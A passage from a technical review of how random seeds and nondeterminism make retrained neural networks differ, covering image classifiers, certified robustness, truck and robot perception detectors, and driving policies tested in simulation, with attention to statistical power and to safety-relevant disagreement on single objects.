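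Jordan later repeated the experiment with thousands of runs and varied the length of training. After one epoch, the three sources (initial weights, data order and augmentation) did add up, and changing only one of them gave 25% to 40% less variance than changing all three. After 64 epochs, changing the initial weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and changing all three gave 0.160. Jordan also multiplied one random weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. The dependence on training length may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether initial weights or data order mattered more, since at least one of them used a learning rate below the optimum, which slows training.

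Jordan saw a similar effect from changing only the first batch of training images. Reusing the old network's seeds therefore probably won't keep an updated network close to it if engineers have added new recordings. The first few batches will be different, and the new network will probably differ from the old one about as much as if the engineers had changed the seed as well.

### How early the paths separate

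Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, worked out when in training a small change matters most. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and altered the copy slightly. They then trained both networks with identical data order, augmentation and arithmetic, so any difference between them at the end must come from the alteration.

They compared the finished networks mainly by their loss barrier. Loss is the error measure that training reduces. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two sets of final weights and $\ell$ is the loss on the training data, the barrier is

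$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\bigr) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Bigr]$$

They blended the two networks' weights in every proportion and measured the barrier, which is how much worse the worst blend did than the networks themselves. A barrier near zero means that training took both copies to the same region of good solutions, while a high one means that it took them to separate regions.

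For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Past the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to have any effect. Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies had learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

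This seems to contradict an experiment by Summers and Dinneen. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then introduced randomness, and still got almost the full spread in accuracy. They concluded that the start of training is not particularly sensitive. But their randomness continued for the remaining 450 epochs, or about 44,000 training steps, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one alteration and then removed all other randomness. A network that changes little after one small alteration may still change a lot after thousands of them. The two teams also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples. Ordinary training is noisy throughout, so the experiment by Summers and Dinneen is the better guide to what happens when engineers retrain a model. The experiment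 by Kwok and colleagues explains why even a rounding error in the first few steps can be enough to make runs differ.

Kwok and colleagues also found that networks trained first on another task are orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights. Many detectors start from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so experiments that start from scratch may overstate how much retrained detectors differ from one another. The benefit depended on the tasks. Networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and then trained on CIFAR-10 were more stable than networks trained in the reverse order. Some language models became less stable with longer pre-training.

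### Whether a lucky seed gives a better network

Jordan's main experiment was much larger than earlier ones. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. With 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation was 0.15 points, but the most and least accurate networks were 1.4 points apart. Some networks exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

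He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The networks that did well on one half did not also do well on the other, which they should have if they were really better. The best quarter of the networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. After four epochs of training, networks that did well on one half did tend to do well on the other, so networks at that stage do differ in quality.

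To see why the halves can disagree, write $e_i = 1$ if a network gets image $i$ wrong and $e_i = 0$ if it gets it right. The variance of the error rate on $n$ test images, over repeated training, is

$$\text{Var}(\text{test error}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\text{Var}(e_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\text{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The first sum has $n$ terms, so after division by $n^2$ it shrinks as the test set grows. The second has almost $n^2$ terms and does not shrink. The second sum measures whether a network that fails on one image is more likely to fail on others, as a generally poor network would be. With an unlimited supply of images, only this sum would remain, so it determines how much the true error rate varies between networks.

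Jordan found the second sum to be close to zero for fully trained networks. In one of his examples, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.84% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than 2 percentage points from the value expected under independence.

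Subtracting the first sum from the measured variance, and rescaling by $n/(n-1)$, estimates how much the networks differ in true accuracy. After four epochs, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points. Independent errors would account for only 0.22, which leaves a true spread of 0.52. After 64 epochs, the measured standard deviation on the test set was 0.15 points, but the true spread was only 0.033. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated true spread was 0.034 points. In these last two cases, retraining until the test score looks good does almost nothing for true accuracy.

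The measured spread can also understate a real change. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, while the estimated true spread more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.075.

The networks can still give different answers for the same image. Independent errors are close to case B of the previous section, in which each network misses different pedestrians. In Jordan's example, almost two thirds of seeds produce a network that misclassifies the first image.

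### Why some of the variance is unavoidable

Jordan also argues that the spread on a finite test set follows from a desirable property, calibration. Suppose a developer trains many networks and collects the images that 30% of them label "dog". The networks are calibrated as a group if about 30% of those images show dogs and the same holds for every other percentage and class. Their disagreement then reliably measures how uncertain the answer is. Networks that always agreed but sometimes made mistakes could not be calibrated, because they would be unanimous about wrong answers.

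For a yes/no task, calibration is enough to work out the variance. Let $q$ be the share of networks that answer "yes" for an image. Among all images with that value, a share $q$ really are "yes". A randomly chosen network is wrong if it answers "yes" when the truth is "no", or the reverse, so its error rate on these images is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

On any one of these images, the networks are wrong with probability $q$ or $1-q$, depending on the truth. Either way, the variance of $e_i$ is $q(1-q)$, exactly half the error rate. Averaging over all images and using the formula for the variance of the test error gives

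$$\text{Var}(\text{test error}) = \frac{\text{err}}{2n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\text{Var}(\text{true error}) \approx \frac{\text{err}}{2n}$$

where err is the average error rate. The approximation holds when the true error rate hardly varies. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. With 1,000 images it is 0.5 points. The usual binomial formula, $\text{err}(1-\text{err})/n$, would give 0.22 and 0.69, because it treats every image as equally uncertain when most are easy and a few are close to a coin toss.

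*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024), the published version of the paper, checks the formula on 511 yes/no tasks made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The formula's predictions accounted for 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks. A developer can use the formula after a single training run, since it requires only an error rate and the size of the test set. For tasks with more than two classes, Jordan proves only a lower limit.

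The earlier version was subtitled "Variance Between Runs of Neural Network Training is Harmless and Inevitable". "Inevitable" refers to the calibration argument. Jordan used "harmless" to mean that every fully trained network performs almost equally well on new images of the same kind, so it does not matter which seed a developer picks. This is well supported for average accuracy, but it does not cover cases where the seed determines whether a particular person is detected.

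Calibration also implies that churn should equal the error rate, because two networks give different answers with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is also the expression for the error rate. Jordan includes a proof that this holds for more than two classes as well, and credits the result to Jiang and colleagues. The two rates were nearly equal for the CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen, with an error rate of 10.0% and a churn of 10.7%. Their ImageNet networks, however, had an error rate of 28.1% and a churn of only 20.7%. Two of these networks therefore agreed on 79.3% of the images although each was right on only 71.9%, so both gave the same wrong answer on at least 7.4% of the images, like the networks in case A.

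### When the test images differ from the training images

Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other datasets and estimated the true spread on each. He called the result a caveat to his paper's title.

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs chosen to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
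| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

On drawings, the variance was nearly 60 times as large as on the ordinary validation set. The networks had almost the same accuracy on photographs like those in their training data, but only some had learned features that also work on drawings. Jordan also found no sign of a generally robust seed, since a network's score on drawings barely predicted its score on ObjectNet.

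This condition is usually called underspecification. Many models can fit the same training data and get the same test score, yet behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that every cyclist in a set of training and test images is riding. One network may learn to recognise cyclists by the wheels, and another by the rider's posture. They can get the same test score and differ only when somebody walks past pushing a bicycle. A stress test tries to expose such differences by scoring the models on inputs that the ordinary test leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues argued for this view in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues cite it among several studies that found that models with similar overall scores performed unacceptably on parts of the data.

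Jordan's figures support the idea of underspecification and show how large the effect is for one network design. The standard deviation of 0.257 points on drawings is large compared with 0.034, but most seeds still scored within half a point of each other. The average score on unfamiliar images varied much less between seeds than the word "underspecification" might suggest.

Jordan found another exception in unstable training procedures. He fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on test data, but their estimated true spread was only 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really did produce much worse models, which the test-data standard deviation alone could not have shown.

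### Whether randomness affects small groups more

Zhuang and colleagues tested two sources of noise separately. In one set of runs they changed the seeds but forced the arithmetic to be deterministic, and in another they fixed the seeds and let the arithmetic vary. They trained ten networks per setting, or five on ImageNet. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, changing only the seeds gave a churn of 14.89%, and letting only the arithmetic vary gave 14.68%. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.10 points in both cases. Like Summers and Dinneen, they conclude that removing only some of the randomness is hardly worth the effort.

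More worryingly, they claim that randomness disproportionately affects small groups. They trained networks to recognise a yes/no attribute in photographs of celebrities. The standard deviation of the false-negative rate (the share of true "yes" cases that a network misses) was 4.6 times as large for men as for everyone. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 faces with the attribute were men's. For older people, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.3 times the overall figure. In CIFAR-100, accuracy on the least stable of the 100 classes had a standard deviation 23 times that of overall accuracy.

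Much of this may be small-sample noise of the kind Jordan describes. If errors are independent, a group's standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Assuming that the test images had the same mix as the training images, the men's false-negative rate would then be about 4.2 times as variable as the overall rate, close to the measured 4.6. The expected factors for older people's accuracy and for one class of CIFAR-100 are 2.1 and 10, both well below the measured values. But groups that are harder to classify also vary more, and the largest of 100 estimates, each from ten runs, will be too high by chance.

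The ratios show that a small group's score from one trained network is unreliable, which matters to a developer who has tested on only a few dozen wheelchair users. They do not show that some seeds produce networks that are truly worse for men. To test that, Zhuang and colleagues would have needed an estimate like Jordan's for each group. Whatever the statistical explanation, the people in the group still get different results from different networks.

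### The cost of deterministic training

Zhuang and colleagues argue that deterministic tools are critical for safety, and they measured how much these tools slow training. They report an overhead of up to 746%, which is the GPU time of deterministic training as a percentage of the ordinary time, so training took about seven and a half times as long. This figure comes from one unfavourable case, a six-layer network with unusually large 7×7 filters on an NVIDIA P100, a GPU from 2016. For the same network, deterministic training took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training on the newer V100 and about twice as long on the T4.

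Deterministic mode added much less time for most standard networks. Among ten widely used designs on the V100, the extra time ranged from 1% for MobileNet to 85% for VGG-19. It depends on which operations a network needs, because deterministic mode restricts the choice of GPU routines and often rules out the fastest one. All of these figures are for GPUs and software that are now several generations old, so they are not a guide to the extra time on current systems.

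Zhuang and colleagues found that training runs can also differ on deterministic hardware. They trained networks on a TPU, a Google chip that always performs its operations in the same order, and put all 50,000 training images into a single batch so that shuffling them would make no mathematical difference. The networks still made different predictions, because shuffling changed the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

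Deterministic training lets investigators rebuild the exact network that was in a vehicle and lets engineers check that a code change had no unintended effect. These are good reasons to accept its overhead. But it doesn't make the network more accurate or make the next version resemble this one. A developer who always uses the same seed still gets one arbitrary network out of the many that training could have produced, without seeing the others.

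### Differences in confidence and robustness

Two networks can also have similar accuracy and low churn but differ in confidence. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 100 small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. They compared each network's confidence values with those of an average over the other 99. In one example, two networks had about the same accuracy and about the same churn relative to that average, but one gave many more uncertain answers. The researchers suggest that such a network might be easier to attack. A detector like this would have more objects close to its operating threshold, and a small change in lighting could push more of them below it. The experiment used tiny networks and an easy task, so it shows only that such hidden differences can exist.

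Le and Cao studied certified robustness, a property that is closer to a safety guarantee. It is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that changing each pixel by at most a limit $\varepsilon$ cannot change the network's answer. They trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and ran a leading verifier on the same 100 images for each.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Average certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
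|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |

The accuracies of the same ten networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Le and Cao describe the spread in robustness as hundreds of times larger. That comparison is not entirely fair, because they stopped training each network as soon as it reached 99.4% on the test set, which forces the accuracies to be nearly equal. They also set the limits on pixel changes in a range where certified robustness falls by about 30 points for each 0.001, so networks that differed by only 0.001 in the change they could typically withstand would produce a spread of about this size. And a failed proof does not always mean that the network is fragile, since the verifier had five minutes per image and may have run out of time on some.

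Even so, the effect is real for these ten networks. If success on different images were independent, the standard deviation for 100 images would be at most about 5 points, and ten seeds would be very unlikely to give one of 28.9. Le and Cao split the images into halves, as Jordan had. The networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966, so seeds that scored high on one half also tended to score high on the other. Jordan had found almost no such correlation for accuracy.

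The two results are compatible. Training pushes every network towards the right answers, and with enough training they all reach nearly the same accuracy. Nothing in ordinary training controls how far an image has to change before the network's answer changes, so that distance can vary with the seed. Jordan's argument would apply to this distance only if robustness failures were independent from image to image, and on MNIST they clearly aren't.

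The same experiment gave weaker results when the networks had to recognise frost in satellite images of Mars. For five of the six limits, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is not much more than independent failures could produce. For the sixth, it was 11.8. The correlation between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that developers can't rely on a seed that did well once to do well again. On MNIST, though, a developer could have used one set of images to pick a more robust network and another to confirm the choice.

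Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers from 2019 to 2026 that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. These gains are all smaller than the largest standard deviation in either of Le and Cao's experiments. This is a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but it doesn't show that the improvements were luck. The 11 papers propose specialised methods for making networks robust, whereas Le and Cao used ordinary training, so their experiments don't show how much the specialised methods vary. For the Mars images, they also used the largest of six standard deviations in the comparison.

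The experiment is small, with one network design, ten seeds and 100 images of 28 by 28 pixels per task. Le and Cao call it preliminary and plan to test larger networks and driving data. Still, it gives developers a reason not to carry a robustness certificate over to a retrained network, because the best and worst of the ten MNIST networks were 83 points apart and the gap did not show in their accuracies.

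## Experiments that retrain detectors for driving and robotics

Researchers who retrain driving detectors can do only a handful of runs, rather than thousands. In *EviScope* (November 2026), Lyu and colleagues trained a camera and radar detector for trucks 14 times to test whether one small addition improved it. The addition looked clearly useful after two pairs of runs, but not after all seven pairs.

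### Seven pairs of runs

The detector detects 12 classes of object, including cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, up to 150 metres away. It starts from 900 candidate positions and refines each one by sampling the images and radar data around it, from the current frame and seven earlier ones. The new module counts the radar returns near each candidate, then sets how widely to sample there and how much weight each frame gets. It adds 5,450 parameters to a network of 64 million. Its initial settings don't affect the output, so the versions with and without the module start training as the same network.

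Lyu and colleagues trained both versions for four epochs with each of seven random seeds. They scored the networks on the validation recordings of TruckScenes, a public dataset of truck drives.

| Seed | NDS without module | NDS with module | Difference in NDS | Difference in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.48 | 40.19 | +1.71 | +0.63 |
| 1 | 38.85 | 40.24 | +1.39 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 37.39 | 37.73 | +0.34 | −0.40 |
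| 3 | 37.34 | 37.44 | +0.10 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 38.60 | 38.16 | −0.44 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 37.55 | 36.54 | −1.01 | −1.26 |
| 6 | 38.69 | 38.80 | +0.11 | −0.24 |
| Mean | 38.13 | 38.44 | +0.31 | −0.27 |

In the first two pairs alone, the gain is about 1.5 NDS, more than the 1.0 between the two best published results. Over all seven pairs, the average gain is 0.31 with a standard error of 0.36, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.2. Average mAP fell by 0.27, with a standard error of 0.22. Lyu and colleagues conclude that they have not shown that there is an improvement, nor that the two versions are equally good.

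If a researcher had trained each version only once, with unrelated seeds, the result would have been one of 49 possible comparisons between runs in the table. The version with the module scores more than 1 NDS higher in 17 of them and more than 1 NDS lower in another 10. More than half of the possible single-run comparisons would therefore have shown a difference as large as the gap at the top of the benchmark.

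The module may also have made training less predictable. Its seven runs have a standard deviation of 1.39 NDS, compared with 0.67 for the baseline, and they include the two best and the worst of the 14 networks. With only seven runs of each, the evidence for a difference in spread is only suggestive, but the difference would matter, if it is real, to a developer who can train only once and has to ship the result.

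Seed effects of this size can hide programming errors. An early version of the module read the radar data at the wrong coordinates, so it received no useful information about the surroundings of each candidate. The network with this faulty module trained without any error message and scored 39.34 NDS, higher than five of the seven networks with the correct module. The error was found only later, when a check of the module's internal outputs showed that it gave the same sampling width everywhere.

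Seed effects can also look like experimental errors. Lyu and colleagues discarded a run that had moved to a different type of GPU after the first epoch. It scored 37.92, while the same seed had scored 40.24 on one type of GPU throughout. They first attributed the lower score to differences in arithmetic between the GPUs. After other seeds scored equally low without a hardware change, they acknowledged that the run might have scored low by chance.

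The best evidence for the module comes from a control experiment in which Lyu and colleagues used three seeds to train a version whose radar inputs were always zero. The real module scored higher by an average of 1.25 NDS (standard error 0.72) and 0.87 mAP (standard error 0.21), and its mAP was higher for all three seeds. However, these seeds include the module's two best runs, and with only three pairs, even the 95% interval for the mAP difference extends slightly below zero.

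In the same experiment, ignoring variation between seeds made the estimated gain look more certain. Lyu and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of scenes from the 75 validation scenes and recalculated the gain, which gave an interval of 0.23 to 1.72 mAP. When they also drew the seeds at random, the interval widened to −0.08 to 2.38 mAP and included zero.

### A gain on distant objects that did not last

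On seed 0, the module helped most with objects 100 to 150 metres away that had 3 to 15 radar returns. The detector found about 126 more of these 2,542 objects, a gain of 4.96 percentage points. This was plausible, since a wider search ought to help most with distant objects that have few radar returns. Four of the first five pairs showed a gain for this group, and the average was 1.68 points.

Lyu and colleagues had picked the group after seeing the results, and among many groups some will show a large gain by chance. Before calculating the figures for the last two seeds, they therefore wrote down that the gain would count as replicated only if both seeds showed it. The gains were −0.67 and −0.59 points, so it did not replicate. Over all seven pairs, the average gain is 1.02 points with a standard error of 0.99.

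Writing the test down in advance was good practice, but two seeds make a weak test. The differences between pairs have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so even if the true gain were 1.68 points, both new pairs would be positive only about 55% of the time, compared with 25% if the module had no effect. The failure removes most of the reason to believe in the gain, but it doesn't show that the module is useless at long range. All seven pairs also used the same validation recordings, so the test did not cover any new roads.

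### What a conclusive answer would cost

The paired differences in NDS have a standard deviation of 0.96. For 80% power, the formula given earlier for the number of pairs yields

$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx 7.8 \times \frac{0.96^2}{0.31^2} \approx 75$$

Lyu and colleagues estimate that the experiment would need about 80 pairs, or 160 training runs, and take roughly 1,200 GPU-days. Each run would take 7.5 GPU-days, or nearly a day on one of their eight-GPU machines, so a single machine would need about five months. They also calculate that with 40 pairs, the average gain would be twice its standard error. An experiment of that size would have only about an even chance of a significant result. They decided that the effect was too small to justify the computing time.

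The estimate assumes that the true gain is 0.31, but seven pairs provide only weak evidence for that figure. If the gain were half as large, the experiment would need about 300 pairs. Detecting a gain of a full point would take only about eight, so Lyu and colleagues had almost enough runs to find a difference like the one between the leading published detectors. A team that can run only seven or eight pairs can therefore check for large gains but can't determine whether small ones are real.

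The module might help more with longer training. In two pairs trained for eight epochs instead of four, the gains were 0.67 and 1.19 NDS. But with only two pairs, the 95% interval for the mean gain is wide, from about −2.4 to 4.2.

### Spread in other perception tasks

Detectors that draw boxes on ordinary photographs seem to vary much less. In *Order Matters*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) modified four detectors by adding a module that reduces duplicate detections. They trained each modified detector with three seeds on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with objects labelled in 80 classes. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision, and the average gains over the unmodified detectors were 0.4 to 1.1 points.

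These gains are probably real, but the unmodified detectors each have only one score. Wu and colleagues' comparison is reliable if the baselines vary as little between runs as the modified versions do. That assumption is worth checking because the two versions of the truck detector had quite different spreads.

A vehicle also needs to know how things move. Scene flow is an estimate of how far each lidar point travels between one scan and the next, a tenth of a second later. In *ZeroFlow*, Vedder, Peri and colleagues (2023) compared labels from a slow automatic method with human labels, training one network three times on each to test whether chance could explain the difference in error. The average error was 0.085 to 0.091 metres with automatic labels and 0.070 to 0.073 metres with human ones. Three runs were enough to rule out chance because the difference was several times the spread between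 runs.

Most of the spread came from moving objects. With automatic labels, the error on moving objects varied between 0.224 and 0.240 metres, while the error on the static background stayed at 0.010 or 0.011. Over a tenth of a second, that difference of 0.016 metres corresponds to a speed difference of 0.16 metres per second. Vedder and colleagues point out that the lidar is accurate only to within plus or minus 3 centimetres, ten times the deviation in their overall score. The comparison is of limited use because the score is an average over tens of thousands of points, not the estimate for one cyclist.

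Occupancy networks divide the space around a vehicle into small cubes and label each one as empty or as part of a car, road, tree and so on. In *VoxDet*, Li, Yu and Alahi (2025) keep an extra training objective from earlier work because it stabilises training, and they report that it also makes results more robust across runs. One step in their design raised the average overlap with the true labels from 16.28% to 16.42%. A single pair of runs could not establish this 0.14-point gain, even if occupancy networks were as stable as the COCO detectors.

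Li and colleagues also describe an error that more training runs would not reveal. The labels in a widely used occupancy dataset combine several scans, so a moving car leaves a trail and appears far too long. Networks learn to predict these long cars and score higher on the benchmark for doing so. Every run uses the same faulty labels, so retrained networks could agree closely and score well but still be wrong about where a moving car ends.

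By far the largest spread comes from adapting a general model with very few examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a large vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input) adapted to new detection tasks, such as aerial photography and industrial inspection, with ten labelled images per task. Over three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score.

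| Task | Runs | Average result | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D detection, COCO, four detectors | 3 each | 48.7 to 53.0 AP | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 3D detection, TruckScenes baseline | 7 | 25.85 mAP | 0.45 | 1.7% |
| 3D detection, TruckScenes baseline | 7 | 38.13 NDS | 0.67 | 1.8% |
| Scene flow, human labels | 3 | 0.071 m error | 0.0015 m | 2% |
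| Scene flow, automatic labels | 3 | 0.088 m error | 0.003 m | 3% |
| Adaptation with ten images, eight datasets | 3 each | 4.4 to 20.7 mAP | 0.8 to 7.6 | 12% to 43% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the scores measure different things and three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. But the few-sample results vary about a hundred times as much as those on COCO, a difference too large for these problems to explain.

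### Rare classes and the choice of score

Lyu and colleagues report average precision by class for three of their baseline networks. These results show that 3D detection is not generally unstable.

| Class | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 57.8 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Motorcycle | 46.6 | 48.3 | 43.7 |
| Bicycle | 12.5 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Pedestrian | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Barrier | 2.9 | 4.5 | 15.1 |
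| Bus | 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Animal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The score for cars has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, or 0.3% of its average, about the same as for the COCO detectors. The score for barriers ranges from 2.9 to 15.1. The training and validation data together contain fewer than 200 barriers beyond 100 metres. Since mAP gives all 12 classes equal weight, the change in the barrier score alone moves mAP by 1.0 point and NDS by 0.5.

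Such jumps likely occur because many validation frames show the same objects. The 2,995 frames come from only 75 scenes, so the same barrier can appear in dozens of them, and a network that fails to recognise it misses it in all of them. COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, by contrast, are mostly unrelated. Lyu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Rare classes do not always have a large spread in scores across seeds. The score for animals is zero on all three seeds because the detector never learned the class. Pedestrian scores are low but fairly steady in the baseline. With the module, they were 12.5, 7.9 and 11.8. The module appears to improve pedestrian detection by 2.1 points on seed 0 and reduce it by 1.5 on seed 1, so neither result is good evidence of its effect on pedestrian detection.

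The run-to-run spread also depends on which overall score is used. When the seven baseline NDS scores are split into their two halves, the standard deviation is 0.23 for the half based on mAP and 0.60 for the half based on measurement errors. Most of the spread in NDS therefore comes from how well the networks measure objects, and much less from whether they find them. Variation in these measurements matters for driving because the software that predicts where a cyclist is going depends on heading and speed.

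### Long range and little data

It is harder to attribute the instability to distance. Across seeds, the difference in recall between the two versions had a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the distant objects with 3 to 15 radar returns, about seven times the figure of about 0.37 points for all 86,252 objects. But the distant group is 34 times smaller, which alone would make its standard deviation nearly six times as large if the networks gained and lost objects independently. Most of the apparent instability at long range may therefore be small-sample noise, like much of the difference between groups that Zhuang and colleagues found in image classifiers.

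Results on other small groups of test data also vary between seeds, whatever their distance. On the 480 frames recorded near underpasses, the real module scored 3.85 NDS below the control without radar information on seed 0, but 1.72 and 2.34 above it on the next two seeds.

Distant pedestrians remain a concern. Of those beyond 100 metres, 98% produce no radar return in the current frame, so the detector must rely on the camera and on earlier frames. Across all classes and distances, one baseline network found 71.4% of the objects with no radar return and 89.6% of those with more than 15 returns. Objects that a network only just detects are the most likely to be missed after retraining, though *EviScope* does not report how often this happens.

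The large spread in the ten-image experiments clearly goes with having little training data, but it also depends on how the model is adapted. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* compares two ways of adapting the same frozen model. Soft prompting trains one to three artificial words, each made of about 4,000 numbers, that the model takes as input along with the image. LoRA trains about 175 million additional weights inside the model. With the same images and seeds, LoRA had the smaller standard deviation on six of eight datasets. The paper reports an average ratio of 7.9 between the two methods' standard deviations, but one extreme dataset inflates that figure, and the median is about 3.6.

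On that extreme dataset, flir-camera-objects, choosing the method with less variance would have meant choosing the worse detector. Soft prompting scored 16.6, 17.0 and 7.0 mAP on the three seeds. LoRA's standard deviation was only 0.15, but its average of 5.0 was lower than soft prompting's worst run and well below the 9.3 that the model scored without adaptation.

Test set size did not predict the spread in these experiments. The dataset with the most test images, 500, was among the least stable, and the one with the fewest, 34, was the most stable. Repeated testing of one fixed model contributed little to the spread, changing the score by less than a point on every dataset. There is some doubt about this check because, on one dataset, the retested model scored about 13, while the comparison of seeds lists 28.8 for the same seed. The two figures may come from different networks or settings.

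Training length may also affect how much runs differ. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, repeatedly trained a car detector from scratch on 3,000 synthetic street images and tested it on both synthetic and real ones. On the real images, the runs differed noticeably until about 80 epochs, after which the standard deviation stayed below one point of average precision. This agrees with Jordan's finding that image classifiers differ more in true accuracy when training stops early. Trials with shortened training can therefore mislead. Lyu and colleagues ran one such trial for a single epoch, and their module appeared to lower the score by 3.98 NDS.

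### Disagreement on single pedestrians and cyclists

The spreads above all describe averages over a test set, a class or a group of objects, so they give only the loose limits derived earlier on churn, the disagreement about single objects. Four of the truck networks with the module found between 79.3% and 80.1% of the 86,252 objects. The best of the four missed 19.9% and the worst missed 20.7%, so the two disagree on at least 0.8% of the objects (about 700) and could disagree on as many as 40.6% (about 35,000).

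Even an exact count would need careful interpretation, because Lyu and colleagues calculated recall without a confidence threshold. They counted any box within 2 metres of an object's centre as a detection, however low its score. By this measure, two networks could both detect a cyclist, one with a confidence of 0.6 and the other with 0.1, although only the first detection would exceed a threshold of 0.4.

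Measuring the disagreement would not require more training. Researchers who still have their trained networks could run them on the same recordings at a realistic threshold, match the boxes to the labelled pedestrians and cyclists, and count how many networks detect each person. Consecutive frames of one person are not independent, so they should also record whether a network misses someone for a single frame or for the whole approach. A tracker can often bridge one missing frame, but it cannot track a person the network never detects.

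## Repeated trials in closed-loop simulation

Recorded data cannot show what happens after a vehicle acts on a wrong detection. In a closed-loop test, a small error can cause a crash or have no effect. Researchers run most of these tests in simulators. They usually retrain a policy, a network that turns sensor data into driving or robot commands, so perception and control vary together.

### Twelve trainings of one driving network

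Concern about random seeds in learned driving goes back to Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a network to imitate an expert driving program, using 10 hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The network receives a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and it outputs steering, throttle and brake. Their NoCrash test has 25 routes, which the car drives in empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision.

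Two of their networks differed only in the training seed but drove differently. One used more throttle and ran into other vehicles more often. The other completed more routes but tended to stop when nothing was in the way, so it ran out of time more often.

To measure the variation, Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times. Their table lists the "estimated variance of the success rate" as 23% in empty streets, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic, but in the text they write that the success rate "can change by up to 42%", which describes a range. The 42% can't be a variance on a scale from 0 to 1, because the largest possible value there is about 0.25. If the table uses squared percentage points, the standard deviation in dense traffic is $\sqrt{42} \approx 6.5$ points. If the text is right, the success rates of the best and worst networks were up to 42 points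 apart.

The caption supports reading the figures as variances, and later results for dense traffic also fit that reading better. When the image-processing part of the network started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, the three figures fell to 4%, 12% and 38%. If these are variances, the 38% for dense traffic corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Another team retrained this version five times and found a standard deviation of 7.1 points in dense traffic, with only 18 points between best and worst. People who cite the 2019 result as "success varied by 42 points" are therefore probably overstating the variation.

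The paper introduces the table with a formula based on the law of total variance, which splits the variation into a part from the initial weights and a part from the training data. But the table combines both parts into one number per traffic level. That number also includes any variation from the simulator.

Codevilla and colleagues conclude that developers need several runs to find the best policy. In a comparison on an older CARLA test, they report the best score from five seeds, which is higher than a single training run would usually achieve.

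### Giving the driving network a simpler picture

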